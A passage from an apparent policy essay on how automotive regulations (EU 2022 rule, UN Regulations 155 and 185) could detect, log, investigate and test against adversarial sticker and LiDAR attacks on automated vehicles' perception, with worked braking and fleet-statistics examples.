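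The EU's 2022 rule covers more events. The car has to log emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, system failures and stops in a minimal risk condition, each with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The log would include hard braking for a phantom, but not driving past a hidden stop sign without hitting anyone, because the car wouldn't have detected its mistake.

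Images matter most for the second condition, because the attacker may remove the object within minutes. A log entry such as "no object detected" would look the same whether the cause was a sticker, a dirty lens or an ordinary software error. The global regulation may help, because a May 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The UN working party adopted a revised version that month.

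At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would include the whole braking distance. If the camera has a 90-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, a sticker 70 centimetres across would be about 22 pixels wide at 30 metres and 67 at 10 metres. An investigator could probably see an odd pattern on the parked car, though perhaps not well enough to reproduce it. During a laser attack on a LiDAR, the images might show only an empty road. To investigate that, the manufacturer would need the raw LiDAR data, including the timing and strength of the echoes.

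The third condition depends on how the manufacturer classifies the event. Regulation 155 requires reports on new cyber-attacks, and the automated-driving rules require reports on safety events. An engineer who finds a missed detection will probably report a safety event, and the security team may never hear of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to change which security problems a manufacturer should report, from the compromise of a safety-relevant control unit to any identified cyber security threat to such a unit. The new wording doesn't require a successful intrusion, but it still refers to the control unit, and in a sticker attack every control unit may be working correctly.

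Manufacturers could find some attacks by comparing events across their fleet. Suppose 200 cars from one fleet pass a junction each day, and one pass in 10,000 normally ends in needless emergency braking. That is an average of 0.02 events a day at the junction, and if the events are independent, the chance of three or more on the same day is about 1 in 760,000. Across 10,000 such junctions, this would happen by chance about once every 11 weeks. An attack that made one car in five brake would cause its third event after about 15 passes, which would take less than two hours in steady traffic.

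Such a cluster would show that something was wrong at the junction, but not whether anyone had intended it. A newly installed mirror could also cause one. To find out, the company would have to send someone to look before the object disappeared. The method wouldn't work against an attacker who kept moving or waited for one particular car. It also relies on events that the cars log, so it would again miss hidden stop signs.

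The UK government's paper includes a recommendation for an independent unit to investigate serious, complex and high-profile collisions involving automated vehicles. After a crash, such a unit could secure the scene and examine both the road and the data. A manufacturer has less incentive to look for a weakness in its own perception system, although it might welcome evidence that someone else caused the crash.

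### Should the law prescribe attack tests?

A regulator could require every car to pass the same attack tests, or it could set a goal and let each manufacturer show how it has met it. The UN rules mostly take the second approach. The EU's 2022 rule combines the two, and its ordinary traffic scenarios show how exact a prescribed test can be. When another vehicle cuts in at a relative speed *v*, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

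*v*/2*β* + *ρ* + *τ*/2,

where *β* is the maximum braking, *ρ* is the time before braking starts, and *τ* is the time it takes to reach full strength. With *v* = 50 km/h, *β* = 6 m/s², *ρ* = 0.1 seconds and *τ* = 0.3 seconds, the limit is 1.41 seconds.

A regulator could repeat this test under the same limit with an adversarial pattern on the other vehicle. If the pattern delayed detection by half a second, a car that only just passed the normal test would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 33 km/h. Every manufacturer would face the same requirement, and buyers and authorities could compare the results. A fixed test would also guard against a manufacturer underrating the attack in its own risk assessment.

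Choosing the test pattern is difficult. Published patterns mostly failed in the rooftop tests on production cars, so most cars would probably pass a test that used one of them, even if they had no defence against a better one. Manufacturers could also train their networks on the official pattern, as in the camouflage experiments, but this would not necessarily make them resistant to the next one. Keeping the pattern secret would delay this problem, but the pattern might still fool one company's network much more easily than another's.

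Goal-based duties adapt more easily to new attacks. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessment current, so a new attack can oblige them to reassess the risks without any change in the law. They must also notify the approval authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cyber security performance. If resistance to adversarial patches counts towards that performance, retraining a perception network could require notification and perhaps new tests.

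But the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill and independence. An authority that has never tested a driving model against an adaptive attacker may accept a well-written safety case with little evidence behind it. Much of the evidence is confidential, so outside researchers can't easily correct the mistake. The motoring federation FIA describes the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

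A rule could avoid the main weakness of both approaches by prescribing how testers search for an attack rather than which pattern they use. It could require a team with full knowledge of the system, a minimum search time, and measurements of what the vehicle does. The team would design new patterns for each car, and the authority would repeat the most successful ones. This would cost more than a standard test, and teams might differ in skill, but a manufacturer couldn't prepare for it by tuning the car to one known pattern.

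The draft guidance for Regulation 185 already leaves some room for testing attacks through the sensors. An assessor choosing scenarios for *confirmatory testing*, the authority's own check on the manufacturer's evidence, may consider the claims in the safety case and go beyond the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. It would be easy to test a claim that the car stops for a vehicle with a sticker on it, for example. If the safety case doesn't mention attacks, the assessor has to raise the subject.

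As a simpler first step, UNECE's members could use the planned review of Annex 5 to add altered signs, crafted objects, signals sent into perception sensors and poisoned training data to the list of threats, without prescribing specific defences. This would answer SAE's objection to mandating immature technology, and manufacturers could no longer leave these attacks out of their risk assessments as irrelevant.
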